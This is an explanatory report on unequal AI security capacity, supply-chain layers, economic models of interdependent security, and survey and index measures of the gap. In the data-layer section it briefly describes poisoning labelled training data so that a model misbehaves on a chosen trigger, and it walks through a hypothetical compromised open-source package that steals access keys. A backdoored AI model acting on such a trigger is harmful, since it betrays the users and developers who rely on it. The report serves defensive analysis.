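# Unequal AI security capacity between countries and institutions, and the resilience of the global AI supply chain

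## What AI security capacity is, and where the AI supply chain needs it

AI security capacity is the staff, tools, procedures and access to AI models that let a state or institution prevent, detect and recover from attacks that use AI or target AI systems. A large bank may have dozens of analysts monitoring its networks day and night, while a provincial hospital relies on one technician who also handles general IT support. Yet both probably run some of the same software, and the AI they use comes from a small number of companies in a few countries.

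Even with that shared dependence, poor security at one institution may or may not put everyone at risk. A *weak link*, in the strict sense, is a member of a connected system whose failure harms others as well as itself. An institution with very poor security is not a weak link if no one else depends on it.

Many attacks begin with a *vulnerability*, a flaw in software that lets an outsider do something the owner never intended, such as reading a private file. A *patch* is a change to the code that removes the flaw. It protects only those who install it, and its release can put everyone else at greater risk, because an attacker can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw. A flaw that the software's makers do not yet know about is called a *zero-day*, and has no patch. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, points out that AI models that can find zero-days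 by themselves are useful to both defenders and attackers.

### What capacity does during an attack

Security capacity depends first on staff, who must judge at any hour whether an alarm is real and whether to disconnect a system, such as a payroll server the day before payday. They need tools such as login records, scanners that look for known flaws, and backups. AI can do part of this work. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists threat detection, threat analysis and automated response among AI's uses for defenders.

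*Maturity* is how far an institution has established, staffed and tested its security practices, rather than only written them down. It shows most during recovery. An office that has rehearsed restoring its files may be working again the same day, while one with an equally good but untested plan may only then discover that its backups have been blank for months.

Access to models is the newest part of AI security capacity. A capable model can search an institution's own code for flaws before an attacker does, or explain an unfamiliar piece of malicious code in minutes. Most institutions can't build such a model themselves, so they depend on its developer, and sometimes on the developer's government, for access. Even with access, they may not use the model. ComplexDiscovery's *2026 AI Safety Report Flags Escalating Threats*, a digest for security and legal professionals, attributes this partly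 to the lack of standard quality tests for AI security tools, which holds back defenders in critical sectors, while attackers need no such assurance.

A shortage in one part of AI security capacity can waste the others. For example, a model that finds four hundred flaws in an old tax system does little for an office with nobody to write, test and install the fixes.

### Three jobs under one name

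"AI security" can mean three different jobs, which NIST distinguished in the preliminary draft of its Cyber AI Profile guidance, released in December 2025. *Thwarting* means withstanding attacks made with AI, such as a fraudulent email that a model wrote in flawless Swahili. *Securing* means protecting the institution's own AI systems, such as a hospital chatbot that an outsider could trick into revealing patient records. *Defending* means using AI to protect the institution, such as by having a model check network records for signs of a break-in.

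A hospital that uses no AI still has to defend against AI-enabled attacks. Once it buys a chatbot, it must secure that too, so a programme that gives AI tools to weak institutions can add to their burden while it helps them. In a small institution, the same few people do all of this work. NIST has drafted guidance that it now calls the *Cyber SI Profile* (SI stands for "super intelligence"). According to Farmer and Abutouq's *Cyber AI Profiles*, the draft's tables organise all this work under the six functions of NIST's general security framework (govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover). In November 2026, the guidance was still a draft and NIST was reviewing comments on it.

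### A network more than a chain

The AI supply chain is everything people need to build and run AI, from raw materials to the organisations that use the finished systems. Its *resilience* is its ability to keep working, or recover quickly, when part of it fails or is attacked. What to count as part of the chain is partly a matter of choice. *Supply chain* (Brackett, 2026), a brief for the US think tank the Atlantic Council, warns that a very broad definition dilutes priorities and a very narrow one misses risks. *Global giants in the AI supply chain* (Frost, Rishabh and Shreeti, 2026) counts five layers: computing power, infrastructure, data tools, models and applications. That division suits economists who study markets, but it has no separate layer for open-source software, which is rarely sold. This is a serious gap for security because nearly everyone uses open-source software.

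*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) treats the supply chain as a network of organisations. A supplier is *upstream* of any organisation whose AI work depends on what it supplies, and the organisation that receives it is *downstream*. Starting from 36 large model developers, Cen and colleagues ran an automated search of news articles, press releases and company blogs and found about 9,700 organisations with links among them. A problem at one organisation can spread to any organisation downstream of it, directly or through others. A hospital that only uses AI has few or no organisations downstream, which counts against the idea that every weak member endangers the rest. However, the map is a poor guide to such hospitals because it is densest around the large developers, where the search began, and it misses private deals.

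Harm stays *local* when it falls on the institution that failed and the people it serves, and it *travels* when organisations elsewhere suffer too. It can travel through a loss of supply, where goods stop arriving, or a loss of integrity, where goods arrive but someone has tampered with them. Melina Beykou's *How AI is Quietly Becoming a Supply Chain Problem* (RUSI, 2026) recounts how carmakers lost supply in November 2025, when China restricted exports of Nexperia's chips after the Dutch government moved to take control of the firm's European plant. Beykou compares a loss of integrity to swapping defective bolts into a trusted warehouse, so that every product built with them inherits the flaw. People may go on trusting a corrupted delivery for months, whereas they notice a missing one at once.

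### The layers

Materials and chips are at the bottom of the AI supply chain. China produced 99% of the world's primary low-purity gallium in 2025, according to Schnebele's *Gallium* (2026), a US Geological Survey summary. The metal is used in circuits for high-performance computers and telecommunications equipment, among other things. China banned exports of it to the United States in December 2024 and lifted the ban for a year in November 2025, and the suspension now runs only to 27 January 2027, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). Schnebele estimates that American imports of gallium metal still more than doubled in 2025, at a price about 30% higher. The ban seems to have raised costs without cutting off the supply.

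Chips depend on a few firms: Nvidia in the United States designs them, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and ASML in the Netherlands makes the machines that print them. *Beyond TSMC and EUV* (Lin) adds lesser-known inputs, many of which the United States and its allies control. A cyberattack that stopped TSMC's plants would delay AI projects on every continent, and a fault introduced by tampering would reach every buyer of the hardware. But these firms are rich and mostly based in rich states. The danger at this layer comes from depending on so few firms, so helping poorly defended countries would do little to reduce it.

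Data centres and cloud services come next. Companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent out the machines that developers use to train models and customers use to run them (*inference*). *Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (2026) draws on a global census of public cloud hardware that divides countries into a "Compute North" with enough machines to develop AI, a "Compute South" that can mainly run it, and a "Compute Desert" with no meaningful capacity. Outages in the North can disrupt services in countries that rely on its machines. If a data centre in Virginia fails, a ministry in a Compute Desert may lose its service, but a failure at the ministry would not affect the data centre. A country also does not necessarily control the data centres on its territory. Frost and colleagues note that Alibaba and Tencent are building several outside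 China.

The data layer is where the largest AI developers are most likely to depend on small, poorly defended organisations. Models learn partly from examples that people have labelled by hand, such as a scan marked as showing a tumour or an answer marked as rude. Specialist companies organise this work, and many of the labellers are contractors in lower-wage countries. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes this stage as labour-intensive and sensitive to rules on cross-border contracts. An attacker who gets into a labelling firm could *poison* the data by planting examples that teach a model to misbehave in response to a chosen signal. *Securing data in the AI supply chain* (Sherman, 2025) explains that encryption and access controls do not solve this problem. They block unauthorised access, but poisoned examples arrive as part of an ordinary delivery. Developers have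 to filter the data and test the finished model instead.

Nearly every AI system, including commercial ones, also relies on open-source packages, which are code that anyone may use and change. Large companies maintain some packages and unpaid volunteers maintain others, in rich and poor countries alike. Public sites called registries distribute updates, often straight into users' systems, so one corrupted package can spread to thousands of projects, as happened in 2025. Users learn of flaws from public lists such as the US National Vulnerability Database, whose backlog and funding troubles Brackett describes. When the database falls behind, institutions without their own researchers have the fewest other ways to learn of flaws.

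A finished model is a file of numbers, its *weights*, which set the strength of each connection inside it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that building a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Nearly all developers of *frontier models*, the most capable general-purpose models at a given date, are in the United States and China, the two *producer states*. A state that relies on their models is a *dependent state*. Anyone can download an *open-weight* model and run it without the developer's permission. The developer of a *closed* model keeps the weights and lets customers use the model over the internet.

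A dependent state has to weigh the risks of closed models against those of open-weight ones. A closed model's developer, or the developer's government, can withdraw it overnight, but the developer can also repair a fault once for every customer. Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model, which secures the state's access but also makes harmful releases permanent. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) warns that open release of a model with strong hacking capabilities creates a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse. AISI argues that while open models trail closed ones, defenders who can use the closed ones have time to prepare. Defenders without that access benefit much less from the delay.

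Users of open-weight models must also check that the file is safe, and few seem to. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, held over 2.5 million of them in February 2026. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) traced 16,977 models on the site that a security database had flagged, some because the file can run hidden code as it opens. It found 3,757 of these named in the code of more than 5,000 public projects, and over 1,200 deployed applications that referred to flagged models. One flagged model, which classifies the sentiment of text, appeared in 449 code repositories, and other developers had built 24 more models from it. The researchers examined 1,156 files closely and saw no sign that anyone had verified where a model came from. The study measured exposure but did not count victims, and a flagged model does little harm if nobody loads it.

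One partial remedy is a *software bill of materials*, an inventory of every component in a program. *Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management* (2025) reports that the projects behind two standard inventory formats have extended them to AI models.

Deployment is the last layer of the supply chain, and the only one many countries take part in. In *The geography of AI firms*, Rishabh and Shreeti (2026) found AI-producing firms in only 32 of 76 economies, though they excluded firms worth less than $500 million. Elsewhere, hospitals, banks, schools and ministries use AI that others make. When the security of one of these institutions fails, the harm is usually local, such as a hospital's patients losing their privacy or their appointments. The harm spreads when other institutions depend on the one attacked, as they do on a payment system, or when an attacker uses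 its machines and passwords to get into other organisations' systems.

### One bad update, two users

Imagine a small open-source package, Datefold, that converts dates between formats. One programmer maintains it in her evenings. Thousands of AI systems use it to tidy documents before a model reads them, and most of their owners don't know this because Datefold is included in a larger package. An attacker uses a convincing email to trick the programmer into revealing her password, then publishes a new version. It still converts dates, but it also copies passwords and access keys from any machine that runs it to a server abroad.

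A large insurer waits a week before installing any update that is not urgent. One developer in a hurry ignores the rule, and on Monday afternoon a monitoring tool shows his laptop sending data to an unfamiliar address. The analyst on duty disconnects the laptop. She uses an AI model to compare the new version of Datefold with the old one and finds the added lines within the hour. The insurer keeps a bill of materials, so by evening her team has found two more machines with the bad version. They cancel every key those machines held. On Tuesday she reports the package to the registry and to the national *incident response team*, the office that receives reports of cyberattacks and coordinates the response. On Wednesday the registry removes the bad version and the maintainer publishes a clean one.

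A provincial health department uses a contractor-built chatbot to book appointments. Updates install automatically overnight, so by Tuesday morning the chatbot is running the bad version and the attacker has its keys. The department records its network traffic, but nobody reads the records. The national team emails a warning on Wednesday, which the department's only technician opens on Thursday. He has never heard of Datefold and has no inventory to check for it. On Friday the contractor calls, and together they install the clean version. This stops the copying, and the technician believes the problem is solved. But nobody cancels the keys, and the following Monday the attacker uses one to log in and download the patient files.

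The harm may stop with those patients, but it spreads if the same keys open the contractor's own systems, which it uses to serve thirty other hospitals. The trouble began upstream of both users, with a maintainer who had no security staff, and the wealth of the maintainer's country made no difference. The insurer's report took an analyst one morning to produce. It came a day too late for the health department, but it protected thousands of Datefold users who had not yet installed the update.

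## Economic models: when one weak member endangers the rest

In the Datefold example, one programmer's stolen password exposed thousands of users, and one insurer's report then protected many of them. Economists model these two effects differently. Helping a weak member makes everyone safer in some systems and only that member in others, so the choice of model affects where to spend money on security.

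### The lowest wall and the highest

Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, compared rules for combining people's efforts into a *public good*, something that benefits everyone whether or not they helped provide it. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, applied the rules to computer systems and illustrated them with a walled city. If attackers can climb over the lowest stretch of the wall, the city has *weakest-link* security, which depends only on the smallest effort. If the wall's strength depends on the sum of all the builders' work, the city has *total effort* security. If the city has several walls and only the highest matters, it has *best-shot* security.

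The AI supply chain has examples of each. A developer that keeps copies of a closed model's weights in five data centres has weakest-link security against theft, because a thief needs only one copy. Volunteers who check an open-source package for flaws come close to total effort, since an extra hour of reading helps no matter who does it. Writing a patch is best-shot, because once one skilled team has published a good patch, a second team's version adds little.

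Varian assumes that each member considers only its own costs and benefits. Under total effort or best-shot, the member with the most to gain per unit of cost then does all the work, and the others *free-ride*, benefiting without contributing. Free-riding is harder in a weakest-link system, because a member that slackens lowers its own security along with everyone else's. Hirshleifer concluded that shortfalls tend to be milder under the weakest-link rule and worse under best-shot, and Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, found the same pattern in laboratory experiments. By this reasoning, self-interest is most likely to leave too little work done on jobs like patching open-source code, which one capable team could do for everybody.

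In weakest-link systems, by contrast, Varian shows that security can rise no higher than the level that suits the member with the least to gain per unit of cost. If one of the five data centres can afford only a padlock, extra guards at the other four are a waste of money, and the four would do better to buy the fifth a stronger door. The problem grows with the size of the group, because a larger group is more likely to include a member for whom security is very expensive.

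### Ten suppliers in a chain

Real supply chains rarely follow the weakest-link rule strictly, because even a well-run supplier can be breached. Suppose a developer depends on ten well-run suppliers, each with a 2% chance of a breach in a given year, and any breach harms the developer. If the breaches are independent, the chance that all ten suppliers avoid a breach is 0.98^10, or 81.7%. The developer therefore has an 18.3% chance of being harmed each year, or roughly one year in every five or six.

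If one supplier's chance is instead 20%, the developer's risk rises to 33.3%. Cutting the weak supplier's chance to 2% would return the risk to 18.3%, while making the other nine perfectly secure would still leave it at 20%.

Fixing the weak supplier is only narrowly better than perfecting the other nine, and the result depends on the numbers. Taking one percentage point off the weak supplier's risk lowers the developer's risk by 0.83 points, compared with 0.68 points for one of the others. But if the weak supplier's risk were 15%, perfecting the other nine would be better, leaving the developer with a risk of 15%. Cost is usually a better reason to start with the weak supplier. A firm with no backups and shared passwords can remove a lot of risk cheaply, whereas no amount of money will take a well-run firm from 2% to zero.

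The calculation also assumes that every breach reaches the developer. If only one in ten breaches at the weak supplier reached the developer, that supplier would add 2% to the developer's risk, the same as any other supplier. It would still be badly defended, but most of the damage would fall on the supplier itself and its customers.

When suppliers can replace each other, however, a weak member can make the system more resilient. Suppose the developer can run its model with either of two cloud companies. At the moment it needs them, one has a 2% chance of being down and the other 20%. If their failures are independent, adding the less reliable company as a backup cuts the developer's risk of losing service from 2% to 0.4%. But the backup protects only against loss of supply. If both companies hold a copy of the model's weights, thieves can steal them from either one.

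It is a strong assumption that the two companies fail independently. If both also run a piece of software with a flaw that has a 1% chance of taking them down together, the chance of a joint failure rises from 0.4% to about 1.4%. Making the weak company as reliable as the strong one would reduce the risk only to about 1.04%, while removing the shared flaw would bring it back to 0.4%. Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) warn in *SoK*, a review of AI in critical infrastructure, that a compromised AI supply chain can expose otherwise independent organisations to this kind of common failure. Adding backups can also make a system less reliable when the people responsible for each one count on the others, as Cheng (2005) shows in *Redundancy and Reliability*.

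### When a neighbour's weakness makes protection a poor buy

So far, each supplier's risk has been a fixed number. In practice, organisations choose how much to spend on security, and that choice can depend on what their neighbours do. Kunreuther and Heal (2002) modelled this in *Interdependent Security*, using airlines as the example. An airline that screens all its own luggage can still lose a plane to a bomb in a bag transferred from an airline that doesn't. They then extended the idea to computer networks. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) draws on it to argue that financial firms will spend too little on securing AI agents.

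In a hypothetical example, two data-labelling firms, Alder and Birch, exchange files. Each can pay a cost *c* for protection. An unprotected firm has a probability *p* of suffering a loss *L* through its own systems, and protection removes that risk. There is also a probability *q* that an attacker comes through an unprotected firm and causes the same loss at its neighbour, even if the neighbour is protected. A firm can suffer the loss only once.

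If Birch has protection, Alder faces only the risk from its own systems. It can pay *c* for protection or accept an expected loss of *pL*, so protection is worth buying if *c* is less than *pL*.

If Birch has no protection, Alder's expected cost with protection is *c* + *qL*, because the risk from Birch remains. Without protection, its expected cost is *pL* + (1 − *p*)*qL*. The factor (1 − *p*) is there because an attack through Birch adds to the damage only if Alder has not already suffered the loss. Comparing the two costs shows that protection is worth buying only if *c* is less than *p*(1 − *q*)*L*, a stricter limit than *pL*. Protection is worth less to Alder when Birch is exposed, because Alder may pay for it and still suffer the loss.

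Now put in some numbers, in thousands of dollars. Let the loss be 100, the cost of protection 17, *p* 0.2 and *q* 0.3. Alder will pay up to 20 for protection if Birch has it, but only up to 14 if Birch doesn't. The expected costs are:

| | Birch protects itself | Birch does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Alder protects itself** | Alder 17, Birch 17 | Alder 47, Birch 20 |
| **Alder does not** | Alder 20, Birch 47 | Alder 44, Birch 44 |

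If both firms have protection, a firm that dropped it alone would see its costs rise from 17 to 20. If neither has protection, a firm that bought it alone would see its costs rise from 44 to 47. Both situations are therefore *Nash equilibria*, meaning that neither firm can do better by changing course alone. Two sensible firms can stay unprotected indefinitely, at a cost of 44 each, even though each would pay only 17 if both bought protection.

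A subsidy of just over 3 is enough to get Alder to buy protection. Protection is now worth 20 to Birch, so Birch buys it too, and their combined expected cost falls from 88 to 34. Alder would then keep its protection even if the subsidy ended. *Modeling interdependent risks* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2007) shows that in larger groups, the smallest set of members that can tip the rest into buying protection is also the cheapest to subsidize.

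This result is attractive for an aid programme because a small, temporary payment to one institution produces lasting protection at two. But it works only when the cost of protection falls between the two ceilings, here 14 and 20. That range is *pqL* wide, so it almost disappears when little harm passes between neighbours. The example also uses a high value of *q*. For computer networks, Kunreuther and Heal assume that *q* is no larger than *p*, because a computer must catch a virus before it can pass it on. A *q* larger than *p* makes sense if attackers want Alder mainly as a way into Birch. If *q* were 0.2, a subsidy of just over 1 would be enough.

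Larger networks are harder to tip. Unlike a bomb, which can destroy only one plane, a virus can copy itself to every machine it reaches. Suppose ten firms like Alder all exchange files, and each unprotected firm separately endangers the others. With the same numbers, protection is worth 17 to a firm only after all nine of the others have it, so a programme would have to pay nine firms instead of making a small payment to one. Kunreuther and Heal show that the incentive to be the only protected member falls to zero as the network grows without limit.

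The two firms have been identical so far, so the example has not covered unequal capacity. Heal and Kunreuther later extended the model to parties with different costs and risks. Suppose Alder is in a rich country and can protect itself for 10, while Birch has to recruit scarce staff and would pay 25. Alder buys protection whatever Birch does, but Birch never buys it, because it is worth at most 20 to Birch. Alder's expected cost is 40, made up of 10 for protection and 30 in expected losses from the risk Birch poses. If Alder gives Birch just over 5 towards protection, Birch buys it, that risk disappears, and Alder's total cost falls to about 15.

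This self-interested case for aid depends entirely on *q*. If attackers can't get from Birch to Alder, Alder gains nothing from the payment, and the case for helping Birch has to rest on Birch's own losses. Many hospitals and ministries that use AI but supply nobody else in the chain may be close to this position.

Besides subsidies, a fine of just over 3 on any firm without protection would tip Alder and Birch into protecting themselves. Kunreuther and Heal point out that nobody has to pay the fine if everyone complies, but it would add to the costs of an institution that cannot comply. Kunreuther and Heal also suggest that protected airlines could refuse bags from unprotected ones. A large AI developer could likewise drop suppliers that fail a security test. That would remove the danger to the developer without making the supplier any safer, and it may push firms in poorer countries out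 of the market.

The model's most doubtful assumption is that *p* and *q* stay fixed, because attackers choose their targets. Kunreuther and Heal illustrate this with burglar alarms. If a thief picks one of ten houses at random, each has a one-in-ten chance of being robbed. When one owner puts up a sign advertising an alarm, the chance for each of the others rises to one in nine. Similarly, an aid programme that visibly strengthens one province's hospitals might send criminals to the next province. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026) notes that when attackers pick their targets, members can spend too much on security, the reverse of the usual finding.

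Hidden protection can instead benefit people who haven't bought it. Kunreuther and Heal cite research on LoJack, a car-tracking device that thieves can't detect. Because any car might have one, buyers received less than 10% of the total benefit. Shared monitoring that attackers can't see might also protect institutions outside an aid programme, but few institutions would have reason to pay for it themselves.

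### Attackers count costs too

Many writers on AI and security ask whether AI favours attackers or defenders in general. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) collects nine arguments for each side. Slayton (2017), in *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense*, considers the general question a mistake. She defines the balance by comparing the value of an attack to the attacker, minus its cost, with the value of defence to the defender, minus its cost, so the balance can differ for every pair of opponents and every goal.

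Her main example is Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium enrichment machinery. By her estimate it probably cost the United States and Israel more than it cost Iran, and it delayed the nuclear programme by less than three months. The attackers had to break into the computers and also learn in detail how engineers ran the centrifuges, which was harder. Much of that knowledge had never been written down.

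Slayton attributes most failures of defence to poor management. The same software can make an attack expensive if an organisation keeps it up to date and scans for flaws, or cheap if the organisation manages it badly. On this account, a single AI model could favour the defender at a well-run bank and the attacker at a badly run clinic. This describes unequal capacity better than a single global balance between attack and defence does, though Slayton wrote before AI could do much of the skilled work that dominated the costs on both sides.

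*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) examines what happens to *trailing-edge organisations* when AI makes attacks cheaper. These organisations rely on old systems, have few security staff and install patches late. Many have escaped serious attacks because skilled criminals are scarce and have better targets. Suppose that attacking a small clinic takes $3,000 worth of a criminal's time, and one attempt in fifty produces a $50,000 ransom. The expected return is $1,000, so the attack would lose money on average. If AI reduces the cost to $300, the attack becomes profitable even though the clinic's security is the same.

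AI also gives defenders less time to respond. Turning a newly released patch into a working attack used to take considerable skill, but Murphy and Stone describe researchers doing it within hours with models that are now well behind the frontier. An organisation that takes two months to install a patch is therefore exposed for more of that time.

Defenders have the same technology, but Murphy and Stone expect trailing-edge organisations to benefit less from it. AI can write a fix quickly, but the delay is usually in installing it. AI can also list every machine on a network, but someone has to connect the tool to the organisation's particular mix of old equipment. These organisations benefit indirectly, without any work of their own, when large software companies use AI to make products safer for all their customers.

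Running costs may widen the gap. *Tipping the Scales* (2025) warns that if the most powerful AI remains expensive to run, defenders may be unable to afford it for all their systems, while attackers can concentrate it on one part. *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026) describes the same imbalance in game-theoretic terms, with a defender who must hold every entry point and an attacker who needs only one.

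One objection, based on Alder and Birch's model, is that more attacks should lead to more investment, because if AI raises *p*, it also raises *pL*, the most that a firm will pay for protection. Murphy and Stone agree that organisations spend more once attackers have hit them, but that spending comes after the damage. The model also assumes that a firm has protection as soon as it decides to buy it. In practice, there won't be enough specialists if many organisations start recruiting at once, and replacing old systems can take years. Equifax, the American credit agency, knew of serious weaknesses in its patching well before its 2017 breach and had not fixed them.

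Murphy and Stone also point out that a breach harms people who had no say in the organisation's budget, such as customers whose passwords leak. This is a good reason for governments to intervene, and Murphy and Stone propose subsidised security audits and a right for customers to sue firms that neglect reasonable precautions. Varian similarly found that, in a weakest-link system, making members pay for every failure does not generally produce the right level of care, but making them pay when they fall below a set standard can. Neither argument shows that trailing-edge organisations endanger the AI supply chain itself. Most of the victims Murphy and Stone describe are downstream of the organisation that failed.

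### Failing together

Harm can spread widely even when no member is weaker than the rest. *Financial Stability Risks Mount as Artificial Intelligence Fuels Cyberattacks*, published by the International Monetary Fund (IMF) in May 2026, is mainly about this danger. Banks around the world use the same operating systems, cloud services and payment networks. If AI helps attackers find a flaw in one of these before anyone can patch it, they can strike many banks at once. The IMF warns that this could disrupt payments, cause a shortage of ready cash and force sales of assets.

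A small calculation shows why simultaneous outages matter more than frequent ones. If ten banks each have a 2% chance of a serious outage in a given year, and the outages are independent, the chance that all ten suffer one in the same year is effectively zero. If instead about half of each bank's risk comes from a shared flaw that has a 1% chance of striking them all, each bank's total risk is still 2%, so a supervisor who examined each bank separately would see no change. The chance that at least one bank has an outage falls from 18.3% to 10.6%, but the chance that all ten go down together rises to 1%.

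*Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector* (Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues, 2026), a longer IMF study from June, adds that many banks depend on the same few providers and that information about how easily they could switch is limited. It also argues that banks have too little private incentive to reduce these risks, since much of the damage would fall on others. *How Central Banks Can Contain Financial Stability Risks as AI Accelerates Change* (Adrian, 2026) later extended the concern to trading, where AI systems following similar strategies could move markets in the same direction.

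The IMF connects this to unequal capacity, because poorer countries use the same infrastructure as rich ones but have fewer specialists and less access to advanced defensive AI. Adrian and colleagues expect banks in these countries to install patches more slowly, partly because they rely more on small software vendors. These are sound reasons to expect a shared flaw to harm poorer countries more.

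The IMF also argues that uneven oversight could weaken the whole connected system, but this is less certain. A flaw in a common cloud service would hit well-run and badly run banks alike, and training staff at the badly run banks would not remove it. A badly run bank's slow recovery would hurt banks elsewhere only if they were waiting for payments from it, or if attackers could use its connections to get further. That may be true of a large clearing bank but is much less likely of a rural lender. The most direct remedies for the risk that most concerns the IMF are to fix the shared component and to limit how far a failure can spread. To limit the spread, the IMF recommends controls that stop an intruder in one system from reaching the rest.

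### The missing numbers

All these models take *p* and *q* as given. Small changes in them can reverse the advice. Here are Alder and Birch again, with the loss still 100 and the cost of protection still 17:

| *p* | *q* | What the firms do | Aid needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.1 | Both buy protection | None |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | Both buy it, or neither does | One payment of just over 3 |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | Neither buys it | Lasting support for both, or a legal requirement |

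In the last case, both firms would still be better off if both were protected, at a cost of 17 each instead of 37. But each would save money by letting the other pay for protection, so paying Alder to buy it would not persuade Birch to do the same. A programme designed for the middle row would fail in this case, and in the top row it would pay for protection the firms were going to buy anyway.

Estimating *p* requires counting both the successful attacks, including those that victims never notice or report, and the organisations that could have been attacked. Even a good estimate may become outdated, because attackers change their targets as costs fall.

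Estimating *q* is harder. If thirty software contractors lose their access keys in a year and attackers use the keys to reach clients in six cases, *q* is 0.2. But the six cases make the news and the other twenty-four attract little notice, so anyone working from published incidents will think that a breach at a contractor nearly always spreads. *q* also depends on direction, because a breach is far more likely to spread from a data centre to a ministry that relies on it than from the ministry to the data centre. Surveys of staffing and security practice can help to estimate *p*, but estimating *q* requires knowing who is connected to whom and what an intruder can do with the connection.

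## Surveys, national indices and network data: how large the gap is

Researchers cannot observe a country's security capacity directly, so they measure things that usually go with it. Some ask managers how prepared they are. Others check whether a government has certain laws and offices, or probe computers over the internet to see how they are configured. The gap looks very different depending on the method.

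### What managers report

The World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026) uses the term *cyber inequity* for unequal security capacity across regions, sectors and organisations of different sizes. The Forum, a Swiss foundation that brings together business and political leaders, surveyed security leaders and other executives from late August to 1 October 2025.

| What respondents reported | Group | Share |
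|---|---|---|
| Their organisation's cyber resilience is insufficient | NGOs | 37% |
| | Public sector | 23% |
| | Private sector | 11% |
| Their organisation lacks critical people and skills | Latin America and the Caribbean | 65% |
| | Sub-Saharan Africa | 63% |
| Their organisation lacks security skills and expertise | Small organisations | 46% |
| | Large organisations | 29% |

Organisations with small revenues were also twice as likely as those with large ones to call their resilience insufficient.

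The World Economic Forum received 873 responses and kept the 804 from people it judged qualified. They came from 92 countries, an average of fewer than nine per country. The Forum gives no count by region, so the 63% for sub-Saharan Africa could be based on thirty organisations or a hundred. In the same region, 70% of the chief executives surveyed said they lacked the skills they needed, but the figures for chief executives are even less reliable because only 105 took part worldwide, an average of about 15 per region.

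About two thirds of the 804 respondents were senior executives, including 316 chief information security officers. An organisation that employs such an officer already has more security staff than the provincial health department in the Datefold example. The survey probably missed most organisations like that department, and so understates how badly off the weakest are.

Respondents also judged their organisations against their own requirements. A bank that must restore payments within an hour may call its resilience insufficient at a level that a charity would consider excellent. This too could make the gap look smaller than it is. However, the survey may exaggerate some differences. Of the organisations that reported insufficient resilience, 85% also reported lacking critical skills, compared with 22% of the highly resilient ones. The same person answered both questions, and a pessimistic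 manager is likely to rate both resilience and skills low.

Year-to-year changes need similar care. The share of organisations that check the security of AI tools before using them rose from 37% to 64% in a year, but the earlier figure comes from the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2025* (2025), which had only 321 respondents. Some of the rise may reflect differences in who answered.

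In the 2026 survey, 77% of organisations used AI in their security work, most often to catch fraudulent emails, but small firms, governments and NGOs used it less than large companies did. More than half of all respondents named a lack of knowledge or skills as an obstacle. The survey may exaggerate the difference in use, because software companies often add AI to products that small offices already have, and those offices may not know they are using it. But an office that doesn't know it has an AI tool can't check whether the tool works, so the survey would still reflect a difference in control.

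The World Economic Forum goes further and says that this unevenness exposes entire supply chains. Among large companies, 65% named weaknesses at suppliers and other outside parties as their greatest challenge, up from 54% a year earlier. Yet only 33% of all organisations map their supply chains comprehensively, and 27% rehearse incidents or recovery with their partners. Most respondents therefore cannot estimate *q*, the chance that a supplier's breach reaches them. Their answers are evidence of a widespread fear, which may be well founded, but they don't show how often a small supplier's failure has spread.

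### Eighty-three questions for a government

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technologies, scores governments instead of organisations in its *Global Cybersecurity Index 2024* (2024). It sends each government 83 questions, 82 of which count towards the score. They cover law, technical measures, organisation, capacity development (such as training and public awareness campaigns) and cooperation. Governments answer yes, partly or no, and support their answers with evidence such as a web link, document or photograph.

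Outside experts recommend a weight for each question, and ITU does not show governments these weights while it collects the answers. For each of the five subjects, ITU multiplies the value of every answer by the question's weight, adds up the results and scales the sum to a score out of 20. The five scores add up to a total out of 100, which places the country in one of five tiers.

Bangladesh, for example, is in the top tier, which requires at least 95 points, so it must have earned at least 15 of the 20 available on every subject. ITU's officials would have checked its evidence that it has, say, a national incident response team. But ITU acknowledges that the index records only whether a measure exists, not how good it is, so a country with a team of three can get the same credit as one with a team of three hundred.

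This helps explain why Bangladesh and Tanzania are one tier above Switzerland and Canada and two above New Zealand, and why Liechtenstein shares the fourth tier with Somalia. ITU describes the index as a measure of *commitment*, and few security specialists would take it as a ranking of how hard these countries are to attack.

Official records can also mislead in the other direction. ITU found that many governments belonged to international security agreements that their own representatives didn't know about. ITU received completed questionnaires from 152 governments and used public sources for the remaining countries. The data dates from 2023 and 2024.

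The index is most useful for showing whether a country has a given institution at all. By 2024, 139 countries had a national incident response team, and 55 had neither a team nor one in preparation. Among high-income countries, 89% had a team, compared with 46% of low-income countries. A country without a team has nobody to send warnings like the one the health department's technician received on Wednesday.

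ITU counted 132 countries with a national strategy, but only 85 of those strategies covered critical infrastructure, included an action plan, involved the affected organisations and provided for regular revision. The average score has risen by 27% since 2020. This increase is good evidence that governments have passed more laws and set up more offices, but weaker evidence that their hospitals are safer.

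### Five stages of maturity

The University of Oxford's Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre tries to measure how developed a country's cybersecurity capacity is, as well as whether it exists. Its Cybersecurity Capacity Maturity Model divides capacity into five dimensions: policy and strategy, culture and society, education and skills, law and regulation, and standards and technology. Each dimension is divided into factors, and each factor into aspects. Assessors place every aspect at one of five stages, which in ascending order are *start-up*, *formative*, *established*, *strategic* and *dynamic*.

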